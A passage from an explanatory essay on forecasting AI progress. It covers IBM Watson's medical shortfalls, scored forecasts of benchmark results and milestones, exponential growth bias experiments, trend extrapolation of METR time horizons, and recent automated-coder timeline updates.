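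The technology mattered too. The language models that overtook DeepQA read untidy text much better, so a project like Chin's would have an easier start today. But a better language model can't supply the results of trials that nobody has run, or make an insurer pay for a drug. Robert Wachter, a specialist in hospital medicine, told IEEE Spectrum in 2015 that the difficulty was "not just a technology problem", and listed social, clinical, policy, ethical and institutional problems.

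### IBM's defence and the uses that worked

IBM argued that Watson saved doctors time and gave patients access to expert knowledge. Andrew Norden, a former IBM health executive, rejected calls for a clinical trial by asking whether anyone had run one on parachutes. The comparison is weak because patients treated without Watson usually still had a trained oncologist, whereas a fall without a parachute is fatal.

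Norden's argument works better for hospitals that had no oncologist. One in Mongolia's capital employed no cancer specialists, and its doctors followed Watson's suggestions almost every time. Manipal Hospitals in India had specialists but not enough of their time. A board of 20 physicians there spent about an hour on each difficult case and had to leave out five for every one it discussed. Watson produced recommendations within seconds, and they matched the board's for the vast majority of patients. These are reports from customers, and nobody had shown that patients did better. Still, they suggest that Watson's value depended as much on what a hospital would otherwise have done as on the quality of its advice.

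Watson had more success outside medicine. Watson Assistant, which answers customers' questions for businesses, became one of IBM's popular AI products. In 2021 IBM claimed 40,000 customers for all its Watson products and 140 million uses a month, up from about 10 million two years earlier. One customer was WellPoint, by then renamed Anthem, which was using Watson Assistant for customer enquiries ten years after it had agreed to bring Watson into medicine. Such enquiries are more like quiz clues than cancer cases are, because many are short and have an answer that the company can look up. If the program fails, a member of staff can take over.

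### Whether the gap persists in 2026

Many published estimates still describe what AI could do if everyone used it well. In 2023 the consulting firm McKinsey and the American Nurses Foundation studied how nurses spend their time and estimated that about 20 percent of a 12-hour shift, or nearly two and a half hours, could be freed up. An earlier McKinsey report estimated that AI, robotics and other technologies could add up to $410 billion in value to health care by 2025, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How AI can enhance clinical productivity*. Readers can easily mistake such figures for forecasts, but the words "could" and "up to" make them almost impossible to score for accuracy.

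McKinsey was more cautious in May 2026. *Ushering in the next era of frontline nursing with AI* said that adopting technology "rarely delivers impact" by itself, and that the full benefit usually comes when hospitals reorganise the work around it. McKinsey sells advice on reorganising work, so it has an interest in this conclusion. In one of its examples, the American hospital group Mercy Health used AI to cut the time nurses spend on end-of-shift notes by 83 percent. If those notes had taken half an hour, the saving would be 25 minutes, or about 3.5 percent of a 12-hour shift. Hospitals would need several more savings of that size to reach 20 percent.

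Programming is a better test because AI's ability there is not in doubt. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, without a corresponding rise in downloads, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. The gap could have a simple cause. Suppose that writing code is 36 percent of the work behind a release, and that AI makes this part 2.8 times as fast while the rest takes as long as before. The time per release falls to

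0.64 + 0.36/2.8 ≈ 0.77

of what it was, so the same team can produce 1.3 times as many releases. The 36 percent is an invented figure, chosen to fit the result, but it shows that a large gain in one task is compatible with a small gain in output. As with AI research, speeding up one step helps only so much: even instant coding would raise releases by only about 56 percent.

The lack of extra downloads suggests that demand is another limit. More releases don't create more users, and people may already have the software they need or may not have time to try anything new.

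McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey published in August, shows a similar pattern across companies. Among firms with revenue above $1 billion, the share that were scaling up AI agents rose from 27 to 40 percent in a year. The share of firms reporting any effect of AI on operating profit stayed at 37 percent. AI's effect on profits may still be growing, because a firm whose gain went from $1 million to $100 million would count the same in both years, and firms that have just started using agents may not see results for some time. The rapid growth in AI companies' revenue also suggests that many customers find the products worth paying for.

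There is still a gap between ability and use, but its cause has changed. IBM never showed that Watson could choose cancer treatments well, so its customers were waiting for an ability that might not have existed. Coding agents do write working programs, but the work beyond writing code limits their effect. That should make the present gap easier to close, though the surveys can't show how long it will take.

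### Writing ability and use as separate forecasts

A claim such as "Watson will transform medicine" combines a forecast of what a system will be able to do with a forecast of what people will do with it. Someone making that claim in 2013 could have written two statements instead:

1. **Ability:** By the end of 2016, Watson will recommend treatments for 500 lung cancer patients it has not seen before. In at least 90 percent of cases, oncologists from several countries who don't know the source will rate its advice as good as a specialist board's or better.
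2. **Use:** By the end of 2018, at least 500 hospitals will be using Watson's cancer advice every week and will have renewed their contracts at least once.

The second statement has a later date because hospitals need time to buy a system, connect it to their records and train staff. It also requires weekly use and renewed contracts because sales figures alone can mislead. For example, the number of hospitals using Watson for Oncology more than quadrupled in the year before STAT reported on the unsafe recommendations.

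Suppose the forecaster gave the ability a 60 percent chance and thought that, if Watson had it, there was a 20 percent chance of that much use. Some hospitals might buy the system even if it did not work well, so the forecaster also allowed a 5 percent chance of widespread use without the ability. The overall chance of widespread use is then

0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 14 percent.

A forecaster impressed by the *Jeopardy!* match might have raised the 60 percent to 90. The chance of widespread use would still have been only 18.5 percent, because the match provided no information about contracts, records or insurance. The first few hospitals to try the system would have provided evidence on those.

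Someone choosing a career or estimating AI's effect on the economy mostly needs a forecast of how widely AI will be used. For some dangers, a forecast of what AI will be able to do matters more, because a system that can break into computer networks can do serious harm even if only one person uses it that way.

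## How past forecasts of AI progress have scored

IBM and its partners overestimated what Watson could do in medicine, while commentators who saw Watson as little more than a search engine underestimated how far AI would advance. A few cases like these can't show which way forecasts usually go wrong. But since 2021, several groups have collected forecasts that name a test, a date and a number, so anyone can check them afterwards.

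### The 2021 contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores AI systems would reach on four tests by 30 June of each of the next four years. The forecasters used Hypermind, a platform that pays for accuracy, with a prize pool of $5,000 for each question. Steinhardt (2022), in *AI Forecasting One Year In*, scored the first round. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, give more exact figures for one of the tests, MMLU.

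| Test | Best score in 2021 | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 6.9% | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 44% | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in videos | | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Recognising images altered to fool the system | | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

Measured in log-odds, the MATH score rose about four times as much as the forecasters expected, and the MMLU score rose almost twice as much. They had given a probability for every possible score, with almost none near either actual result. Many had thought any MATH score above 20 percent extremely unlikely.

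Hypermind's limit on how wide a range people could enter doesn't explain the miss on MATH, though it may have made them look more certain than they were. Eli Lifland, a forecaster with a good record who took part, thought it 90 percent likely that the result would have been above his 95th percentile even without the limit. Steinhardt also commissioned a separate forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record, made with software that didn't have the limit. The 2022 result was at about the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026.

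Steinhardt had also underestimated progress. In 2021 he was surprised that the Hypermind forecasters expected a MATH score above 50 percent by 2025, but AI reached that score three years earlier than they forecast. When his group first released the test, at least one person told them it was pointless because AI was nowhere near able to do it.

Google announced the 50.3 percent result, from a model called Minerva, on the day the forecasts resolved. If it had announced the result a day later, the recorded error for 2022 would have been much smaller, but the forecasters would have been just as wrong about how fast the field was progressing.

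### Forecasts made after the surprise

In July 2022 Steinhardt forecast the best MATH and MMLU scores for June 2023. *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023) found that both forecasts had held up well. The best MATH score was 69.6 percent, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the best MMLU score was 86.4 percent, at the 66th. His median for MATH was therefore slightly too high, although Grey and Segerie describe this as another year in which forecasters underestimated progress.

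The forecasting site Metaculus did slightly better than Steinhardt. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH but again put almost no probability near the true MMLU score.

A forecast's score can depend as much on the rules of the test as on the trend in AI progress. Within weeks of the deadline, researchers reported 84.3 percent on MATH for a version of GPT-4 that could run code. This result didn't count because the forecasts were for systems without a calculator, as in the human competitions. Someone who had correctly predicted what AI could do with ordinary tools would therefore have scored badly.

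A larger tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Some were specialists in subjects such as AI and pandemics, and others were superforecasters, people with a proven record of forecasting many kinds of events. By mid-2025, 38 of the shorter-term questions had resolved, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The two groups were about equally accurate overall. Both underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters were further off, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*. Models scored higher than expected on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a test of understanding long passages.

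According to the reference site Longterm Wiki, the specialists had assigned an average probability of 24.6 percent to the AI outcomes that occurred, and the superforecasters 9.7 percent. One question asked when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The median specialist said 2030 and the median superforecaster said 2035, but systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025.

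The institute's newer panel of experts made a similar error. It forecast a score of 14 percent on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, but by 2026 the best score was 33 percent.

AI researchers have also underestimated how soon some milestones would arrive. In mid-2022, machine-learning experts surveyed by AI Impacts expected it to take years for AI to write a high-school history essay or to answer easily searchable questions better than an expert. According to Grey and Segerie, ChatGPT and GPT-4 did both within months.

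### A forecast overtaken in seven weeks

On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast the longest 50 percent time horizon that METR would measure on software tasks by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20 percent chance of less than about 15 and a 20 percent chance of more than about 40. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), she explains that the trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours, and that she raised her median in case the faster recent trend was real.

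In February, METR published an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon. By early March, Cotra considered her forecast of 24 hours by the end of the year much too low, and guessed that horizons would pass 100 hours by then. The estimate had not proved her forecast wrong, since it was only half as long and its 95 percent interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. She reasoned instead from individual tasks. Opus 4.6 had completed, at least once, 14 of METR's 19 software tasks that would take a person more than 8 hours. With ten months still to go, she no longer found it plausible that AI agents would fail half of all 24-hour tasks in December. METR's old task suite could not reliably measure a 24-hour horizon, because its limit was 16 hours.

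Cotra also predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026. That summer, after a run of AI-generated proofs, she decided that this forecast had failed too. When she looked more closely for Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she found the outcome more ambiguous than she had assumed.

### What the founders of AI expected

The best-known overestimates of AI progress date from the field's first two decades. Muehlhauser (2016) reviewed them for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and read many of the predictions in their original context.

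Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, said in 1957 that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion and write music that critics found aesthetically valuable. Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, thirty years after Simon's deadline. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would set off explosive development in science around 1978. By 1970 he had moved the date for an "ultraintelligent machine" to 1994, give or take ten years. In 1967 Marvin Minsky, another founder, was convinced that researchers would substantially solve the problem of AI "within a generation".

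Others in the field were more cautious than these prominent people. In 1972 Donald Michie surveyed 67 British and American computer scientists who worked on or near AI. Of these, 27 percent expected computers to match adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32 percent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent in more than 50. Most therefore expected it by 2022, which was too early by any common definition of human-level intelligence.

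Some famous examples of early AI hype are weaker evidence of overconfidence than they look. Simon wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do", but in the same passage he expected people to keep an advantage in jobs that involved rough terrain, face-to-face service and some kinds of problem solving. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as predicting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying so, and the article contained basic errors, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald" and misspelling the name of the robot it was about.

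At a panel in 1961, John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, listed what computers could not do. John McCarthy, who had helped found the field of AI, called this picture "static" and almost completely false. He was accusing Pierce of making a fixed-ability forecast. The criticism was fair in principle, but Pierce's doubts about the next few decades proved more accurate than the optimism of McCarthy's colleagues.

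Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, avoided both errors by expecting exponential growth in hardware without assuming that intelligence would follow automatically. He wrote in 1963 that forecasts are usually too conservative because people tend to extend progress along a straight line, while science and technology grow exponentially. He expected electronic components to shrink dramatically within a decade, but he thought that nobody knew how to connect even ten billion of them to work like a brain, and that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future".

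### AI 2027 and the forecasts for 2025

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and become far more capable than people by the end of 2027. Early the next year, the group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable quantities were moving at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. The group later put the figure at about 75 percent. A development that the scenario placed 20 months after publication would take 31 months at 65 percent of the pace and 27 months at 75 percent.

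The authors graded their own work, and their grades differed widely between quantities, which a single percentage doesn't show. One of them wrote in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts that AI companies' revenue was ahead of the scenario. The worst grade was for how much AI speeds up programmers, mainly because the authors had lowered their estimate of the speed-up at the start of 2025, rather than because later progress had been slow.

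In comments on its blog, the AI Futures Project attributes that correction to a trial by METR that appeared after *AI 2027* was written. Sarma and colleagues report that experienced open-source programmers in the trial were 19 percent slower when they used AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them 20 percent faster. *AI 2027* had overestimated what AI was already doing, and an error like that carries over into every later year of the forecast.

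In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, published a forecast for the years up to 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* judges it remarkably accurate but lists some misses. AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy in late 2022, about three years earlier than he had forecast, and the rise in AI-generated propaganda that he had expected did not happen.

The forecasts for 2025 contradict the usual belief that people underestimate test scores and overestimate practical results. In December 2024 Cotra answered a survey about the coming year, with five questions on AI tests and one on revenue. When she scored her answers for Planned Obsolescence, her test forecasts were somewhat too high and her revenue forecast was much too low. She thought she had made the opposite errors in earlier years but had no written forecasts to check. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict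 2025 AI progress* scored 421 people who took the same survey, and some of their test forecasts were also too high.

Short deadlines can make a forecast look worse than it was. The State of AI Report, produced by investors, makes predictions each year for the next twelve months and finds that its misses are more often about timing than direction. In 2023, it predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion training a single model. It marked this wrong a year later, but the prediction later came true. The report defends the strict deadline by arguing that a forecast must be able to be wrong about timing.

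### Experiments on compounding

A popular explanation for underestimates is exponential growth bias. The psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria described it in 1975, after asking people to extend rapidly growing series. In one example, a pollution index stood at 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in successive years. It multiplies by about 2.7 each year, so five years later it would reach about 22,000. In their experiments, it was common for two-thirds of participants to give less than a tenth of the correct answer. Neither graphs nor explaining exponential growth beforehand prevented the error.

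Later researchers found the same bias in people's estimates of debts and retirement savings. Warning people about the bias can help in some settings. In March 2020, Joris Lammers and colleagues asked Americans about the spread of coronavirus, and those told to avoid the bias gave higher estimates.

Meikle argued in his 2018 University of Utah doctoral dissertation, *Unaware or Unaccepting*, that people underestimate AI because they misjudge compounding, and that they also resist conclusions they dislike. He tested this in six online studies of American adults.

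The clearest evidence of the bias comes from a study in which 455 people each imagined putting $1 in a bank at one of six interest rates, then guessed the balance after 20 and 40 years without calculating. The table shows four of the rates.

| Yearly growth | Correct after 20 years | Guessed too low | Correct after 40 years | Guessed too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $6.73 | 61% | $45 | 79% |
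| 25% | $87 | 79% | $7,500 | 88% |
| 50% | $3,325 | 98% | $11 million | 100% |
| 100% | $1.05 million | 92% | $1.1 trillion | 95% |

When people estimated what $1 would grow to in 20 years at 50 percent a year, the median error was $3,285. Almost everyone guessed too low, so a typical guess was only about $40. A straight-line forecast, which adds 50 cents a year, would give $11. People allowed for some compounding, but only about as much as 20 percent annual growth would produce. Over 40 years, the typical guess of about $135 corresponds to growth of only 13 percent a year.

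It is much less clear whether this affects judgments of AI. In September 2017 Meikle asked 213 people when computers would be able to do twelve tasks, or whether they already could. He considered that computers could already do four of them, such as beating a professional at poker. For those four, the median answers ranged from 2020 to 2030, and between 5 and 15 percent of people said "never".

People who hadn't followed the news could give such answers without misjudging any growth rate. One of Meikle's four achievements is also doubtful. He counted identifying types of cancer as something computers had done by 2016, citing a television report about Watson. The respondents who expected this to take until 2030 may have been closer to the truth than he was.

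The study that came closest to testing the theory went against it, finding no sign that the public expected slower progress than experts. Meikle asked 388 people questions about the future of AI that other researchers had already put to experts, and expected the public to name later dates. For a 50 percent chance of AI that can do most human jobs, the public's median answer was 2040, while the experts had said 2045. For a computer that could pass as human in an hour of typed conversation, the public said 2030 and the experts 2040. The experts had answered in 2009 and in about 2013, and Meikle lacked the individual answers needed to test whether the differences were due to chance.

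### Conclusions people would rather avoid

Meikle's other three studies looked at whether people reject unwelcome forecasts. In one, 802 people chose how far computers were ahead of or behind a human or a chimpanzee, and how fast computers were improving. Meikle then showed them what their answers implied for fifty years later. On a scale from 1 to 7, average agreement with this forecast was 4.54 when the comparison was with chimpanzees and 4.29 when it was with humans. The difference was larger among people who had chosen growth of at least 50 percent a year, who averaged 4.89 for chimpanzees and 4.31 for humans.

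Another 639 people read predictions, for example that machines would do most of today's human tasks by 2060. Some versions added that this would free people to pursue their passions, and others that it would cause mass unemployment. Average agreement was 4.15 for the pleasant version, 4.16 for a neutral one and 3.66 for the unpleasant one, a modest drop of about two-fifths of a standard deviation. Some of that drop may not be wishful thinking, because a person can believe that machines will become that capable and still doubt that they will cause mass unemployment.

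The last study, of 909 people, combined fast and slow growth with pleasant and unpleasant outcomes. People were again less willing to accept predictions of unpleasant outcomes, by about a third of a standard deviation. They were also slightly less willing to accept predictions based on fast growth than on slow growth. But fast growth did not make them resist bad news more, although Meikle had expected it to. In the fast-growth version, the number of jobs that machines could do rose by 50 percent a year from 50,000 in 2018. Even this version understated the effect of compounding. Participants read that machines would be able to do essentially all 125 million American jobs by 2055, but at 50 percent a year the number would reach 125 million by 2038.

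### Why skilled forecasters still missed

Exponential growth bias is a plausible reason why someone who has never worked with growth rates might expect AI in ten years to resemble today's. It explains much less about the errors of skilled forecasters, who can calculate growth rather than rely on intuition. Cotra, for example, did the calculation correctly but used a doubling time that was too long.

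The forecasting error on MATH had more to do with a change of method. In 2021, the available results came from models that had to answer without first writing out their reasoning. The researchers who made the test found that accuracy rose only slowly with model size, and said that large gains would require better algorithms. By mid-2022, Google had trained Minerva on 26 billion tokens of mathematical text. Minerva wrote out each solution step by step, and Google took the most common answer from many attempts. Researchers first popularised writing out the steps in January 2022, after the contest closed.

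Steinhardt's success a year later suggests that forecasters can anticipate some improvements. He listed possible ones, such as larger models and better step-by-step reasoning, and estimated how much each might add, and most of them happened. He forgot that larger models usually also learn from more data, but his list was complete enough for a good one-year forecast. No one in 2011 could have written a similar list for the next ten years, because many of the important methods did not exist yet.

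Other errors came from not keeping up with what AI could already do. In the summer of 2022, Hypermind's median forecast for MMLU in June 2023 was 72.5 percent. Steinhardt pointed out at the time that combining two existing models would already give 74.2 percent. Similarly, in the first round of the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, superforecasters gave only a 5 percent chance that the best MATH score would exceed 55 percent by 2024. Minerva reached 50 percent at around the time they made that forecast. *AI 2027* made the opposite mistake, starting from too high an estimate of how much AI was helping programmers.

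Memories of earlier hype could also have made people too cautious. Muehlhauser found that by the mid-1970s most AI researchers had learned to avoid bold predictions. The term "AI winter" comes from a 1984 panel at which senior researchers warned that expectations were again too high. Forecasts of human-level AI became so rare that one collection contains only three published between 1971 and 1992, all based on trends in computing power.

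If such memories were the main cause, AI researchers should have been more pessimistic than outsiders. Meikle's comparison with the public supports this, but in the 2022 tournament superforecasters expected less of AI than the specialists did. Superforecasters often start from how frequently similar things have happened before, which works badly when a field's pace has just changed. Researchers' own expectations are also unstable. Sarma and colleagues report that the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, between two large surveys a year apart. Rewording the same question can shift such dates by 10 to 15 years, so caution is hard to separate from the effect of a survey's wording.

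Forecasters also correct for past errors. One participant in the 2022 tournament wrote that Steinhardt's results were "a warning to not underestimate future progress". Such warnings were familiar by December 2024, and they may be why forecasts of 2025 test scores were too high. Cotra's forecast of time horizons was then too low again in 2026, so always raising her estimates would have helped her in 2026 but hurt in 2025.

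### How firm the pattern is

The usual view is that people underestimate AI's test scores but overestimate its progress toward broad milestones and its practical effects. The table sorts the forecasts, including IBM's medical forecasts for Watson, by subject and direction of error.

| Subject | Forecast too little | Forecast too much |
|---|---|---|
| Test scores | MATH and MMLU in 2022; MATH, MMLU and QuALITY in the tournament; LiveCodeBench Pro | Altered images in 2022; some tests in 2025 |
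| Single achievements | History essays; Diplomacy; Olympiad gold | Chess, from 1957 |
| Human-level AI | None possible yet | Good in 1962; most of the 1972 survey |
| Revenue | Cotra for 2025; *AI 2027* | IBM's investment in Watson Health |
| Effects on work and society | None in these examples | Watson in hospitals; propaganda; help for programmers |

The evidence on test scores is strong for forecasts made in 2021 and 2022 but mixed for later ones. It is also less varied than it looks, because Steinhardt's contest and the tournament both included MATH and MMLU, and one Google model accounts for much of the error on MATH. The question writers also chose difficult new tests that the field wanted to improve on.

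When the best score on a benchmark is still low, a forecast is more likely to be far too low than far too high. The best score on record can't fall, so a MATH forecast of 12.7 percent made when the record was 6.9 could be at most 5.8 points too high, but it could be 87 points too low. Comparing results with the full range of each forecast avoids this problem. The 2022 misses were still serious on that measure, because two of the four results fell far outside the forecast ranges, which should rarely happen to well-calibrated forecasters.

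The record on human-level AI is biased in the other direction, because until human-level AI exists, forecasts of when it will arrive can fail only by being too optimistic. A prediction that it would arrive by 1978 had failed by 1979, but a prediction of 2100 can't yet be shown to be too late. The 42 percent of researchers who said in 1972 that it would take more than fifty years have been right so far, but lists of famous AI predictions seldom include their forecast.

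"Practical effects" combines quantities that have moved differently. Companies' spending on AI grew faster than several forecasters expected, while programmers gained less from it than *AI 2027* assumed. Both can happen because a firm may pay for a tool before it has learned to use it well. Someone who expected all practical effects to fall short of forecasts would have been wrong about revenue in 2025.

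Most of these forecasts looked one to three years ahead. Sarma and colleagues count the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses, and it is most serious for periods of ten years or more. The two roughly ten-year forecasts that are easiest to score were both too early, Simon's for chess by thirty years and Kurzweil's for Watson on a personal computer by three or four.

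## Turning a trend into dates and ranges

A forecaster can use a past rate of change to estimate the level a quantity will reach by a given date, or the date it will reach a given level. The arithmetic is the same, but for forecasts ten years ahead, the estimated level is nearly worthless, while the estimated date can still be useful.

### Levels and dates

Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50 percent time horizon of about 12 hours when Anthropic released it in February 2026. A week earlier, METR had published doubling times of 89 days for a fit that starts with models from 2024, 131 days for one that starts in 2023, and 196 days for one that starts in 2019. The table extends the 12-hour horizon at each rate. A working month is 167 hours, and a working year is 12 working months.

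| Doubling time | Horizon in February 2036 | Reaches a working month | Reaches a working year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 15 billion working years | January 2027 | November 2027 |
| 131 days | 1.5 million working years | June 2027 | September 2028 |
| 196 days | 2,400 working years | February 2028 | January 2030 |

The highest forecast for 2036 is about 6.5 million times the lowest. The forecasts reach a working month in about 340, 500 and 750 days, so those dates differ by little more than a year.

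The doubling time *d* enters the two calculations differently. If the horizon is now *h*, then

level after time *T* = *h* × 2^(*T*/*d*)

wait for threshold *H* = *d* × log₂(*H*/*h*).

In the first formula, *d* is in an exponent, so a modest error in it can change the answer by a factor of thousands or millions. In the second, a 10 percent error in *d* changes the wait by 10 percent. The range of dates still widens for later milestones, and the dates for a working year are already more than two years apart.

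The working-month dates depend on growth continuing for 3.8 more doublings. The levels for 2036 depend on between 19 and 41 more. That would require spending to grow far beyond what the world economy could support, or new methods to take the place of that spending growth. The levels also have no clear meaning, because nobody could time a person on a task that takes 2,400 years.

An error in the starting point also matters less for the dates. Starting from the bottom of METR's interval for Opus 4.6 (5.3 hours) would move the middle date for a working month five months later, and starting from the top (66 hours) would move it almost eleven months earlier.

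The choice of tasks also affects the estimated rate. On METR's older task suite, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days instead of 89. That difference would change the level projected for 2036 about 200-fold, but would shift the date when the trend reaches a working month by only 11 weeks. METR had measured how long humans take on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in the newer suite and estimated the rest, so the rate could change again.

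People still publish level forecasts. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) take a doubling time of seven months and conclude that AI will be over 1,000 times as capable within six years. With METR's other two doubling times, the same calculation gives about 110,000 times or 28 million times. O'Neill and colleagues say that the trend may not apply to real-world tasks, but their estimate would be unreliable even if it did.

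For a ten-year forecast, it helps to ask how slow growth would have to be to miss a threshold. To go from 12 hours to a working month by February 2036, the horizon would need to double every 960 days on average. That is about five times slower than METR's slowest fit, so a forecaster can be fairly confident that the horizon will reach a working month by then without knowing the growth rate precisely.

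### How error grows with distance

The three fits come from one record, so they don't show how far trend forecasts usually miss. Farmer and Lafond measured this in *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015), using the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels and many industrial chemicals. For each technology, they took a past year, estimated the trend from the five yearly changes before it, and forecast every later year with data, up to 20 years ahead. This gave them 6,391 forecasts to score.

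They assume that the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by a constant amount plus a random shock, and that the shocks never wear off. A forecast then goes wrong for two reasons. New shocks accumulate, which adds *t* to the squared error after *t* years. The forecaster has also estimated the trend from only *m* noisy changes, and that mistake is repeated every year, which adds *t*²/*m*. The expected squared error is therefore proportional to

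*t* + *t*²/*m*.

With *m* = 5, this is 1.2 after one year and 30 after ten, so the squared error is 25 times as large and the typical error is five times as large. The next table gives typical errors as multiples of the one-year error.

| Yearly changes used | 5 years ahead | 10 years ahead | 20 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.9 | 5.0 | 9.1 |
| 16 | 2.5 | 3.9 | 6.5 |
| Unlimited | 2.2 | 3.2 | 4.5 |

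More data helps, but even someone who knew the trend exactly would make a ten-year error about three times the one-year error. These errors are measured in logarithms, so if a typical one-year forecast is wrong by a factor of 1.5, an error five times as large means a factor of 1.5⁵, or about 7.6.

The actual errors grew with how far ahead the forecast was, much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Good and bad years tended to come in runs, and Farmer and Lafond had to allow for this to match the data. They also found that technologies with faster trends had larger yearly shocks, typically roughly three-quarters the size of the yearly trend. Time horizons aren't costs, but this is a reason to be wary of assuming that a very fast trend will also be steady.

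Even these ranges are too narrow if a change of method alters the underlying rate, because the formula assumes that the rate is constant. Farmer and Lafond point out that squared errors can grow faster than *t*² when the rate changes. If the rate took a small random step every year, the typical error from those steps would be almost 20 times as large after ten years as after one, rather than five times.

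Some of the 53 technologies did have breaks in their trends, but Farmer and Lafond conclude that these were not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. However, they had left out 13 other technologies whose costs showed no statistically significant improvement over the whole record, and a forecaster in the past could not have known which technologies to leave out. AI's rate of improvement has also changed a good deal. METR's doubling time measured from 2024 is less than half the one measured from 2019. A forecaster who uses only the faster, recent period has about two years of data, which is too little for the full version of the formula because it needs at least four yearly changes.

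### Forecasts that are still open

The AI Futures Project forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive. It defines this as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In April 2026, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* put Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast at mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's at mid-2030. Both forecasts had moved about a year and a half earlier in three months. The two forecasters had previously assumed that time horizons were doubling every 5.5 months, but Kokotajlo now assumed 4 months and Lifland 4.5.

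Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years of work at 80 percent reliability to one year. At his doubling time, this change alone makes his forecast about six months earlier. Opus 4.6's 80 percent horizon was 70 minutes. If it doubled steadily every four months, it would not reach one year of work until about September 2029, so his date of mid-2028 depends on progress speeding up.

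In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two methods that don't use time horizons, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up their programmers. Kokotajlo's inputs for the second were:

- AI currently makes the companies' programmers twice as fast.
- The gain beyond normal speed doubles every five months.
- An automated coder would correspond to programmers working 20 times as fast.

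The gain has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. Estimates of the first input, the current speed-up, range from 1.04 to 1.2 times in a METR study to about 4 times in a survey of Anthropic's staff. Starting from a speed-up of 1.2 would give May 2029, and starting from 4 would give September 2027. This large difference in starting points shifts the date by less than two years, provided the gain keeps doubling at that pace.

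All three methods gave similar dates, which the AI Futures Project found somewhat encouraging. This agreement is weak confirmation, because the same people chose the inputs for all three methods, and they acknowledge that they may have been unconsciously biased toward their existing views.

Brendan Halstead, the third author, thought the model was too confident. It gave him a 70 percent chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and almost 90 percent by January 2035. He reduced these to 60 and 80 percent to allow for things the model leaves out. That leaves a 20 percent chance of a date after January 2035, even though all the August forecasts assume progress as fast as technically feasible. Ranges like this extend to much later dates partly because growth in computing and staff is expected to slow. The AI Futures Project explained to a reader that if the early dates pass, each further step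 takes longer.

The forecasts changed again after METR's November assessment of Anthropic. METR's best guess was a speed-up of about 2 times on well-defined tasks, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and it tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR found no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months but had little confidence in that conclusion.

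Five days later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. A company with such a system would choose AI researchers alone over the best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had put the chance of one arriving before 2029 at only 50 percent.

That is a large change to make because of one report. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the measured speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the group's own model had given less than a 4 percent chance to a speed-up from AI as large as the 1.7 times that the group inferred from METR's report. One of the new estimates, a median of February 2027, comes from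 keeping only the simulated futures that match this surprise, so it relies on a small share of the runs of a model that had just been wrong. The simpler methods gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who also expects fast progress, agreed in *Quickly, There's No Time* that dates should move earlier but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) says a naive extrapolation, in which each speed-up leads to another, implies superintelligence within a year. The starting rate and the rate of acceleration are both uncertain, and a small error in either could move that date a long way. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), most people in the field who worry about extreme risks still expect them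 in a few years rather than a few months.

### How much of the gap comes from definitions

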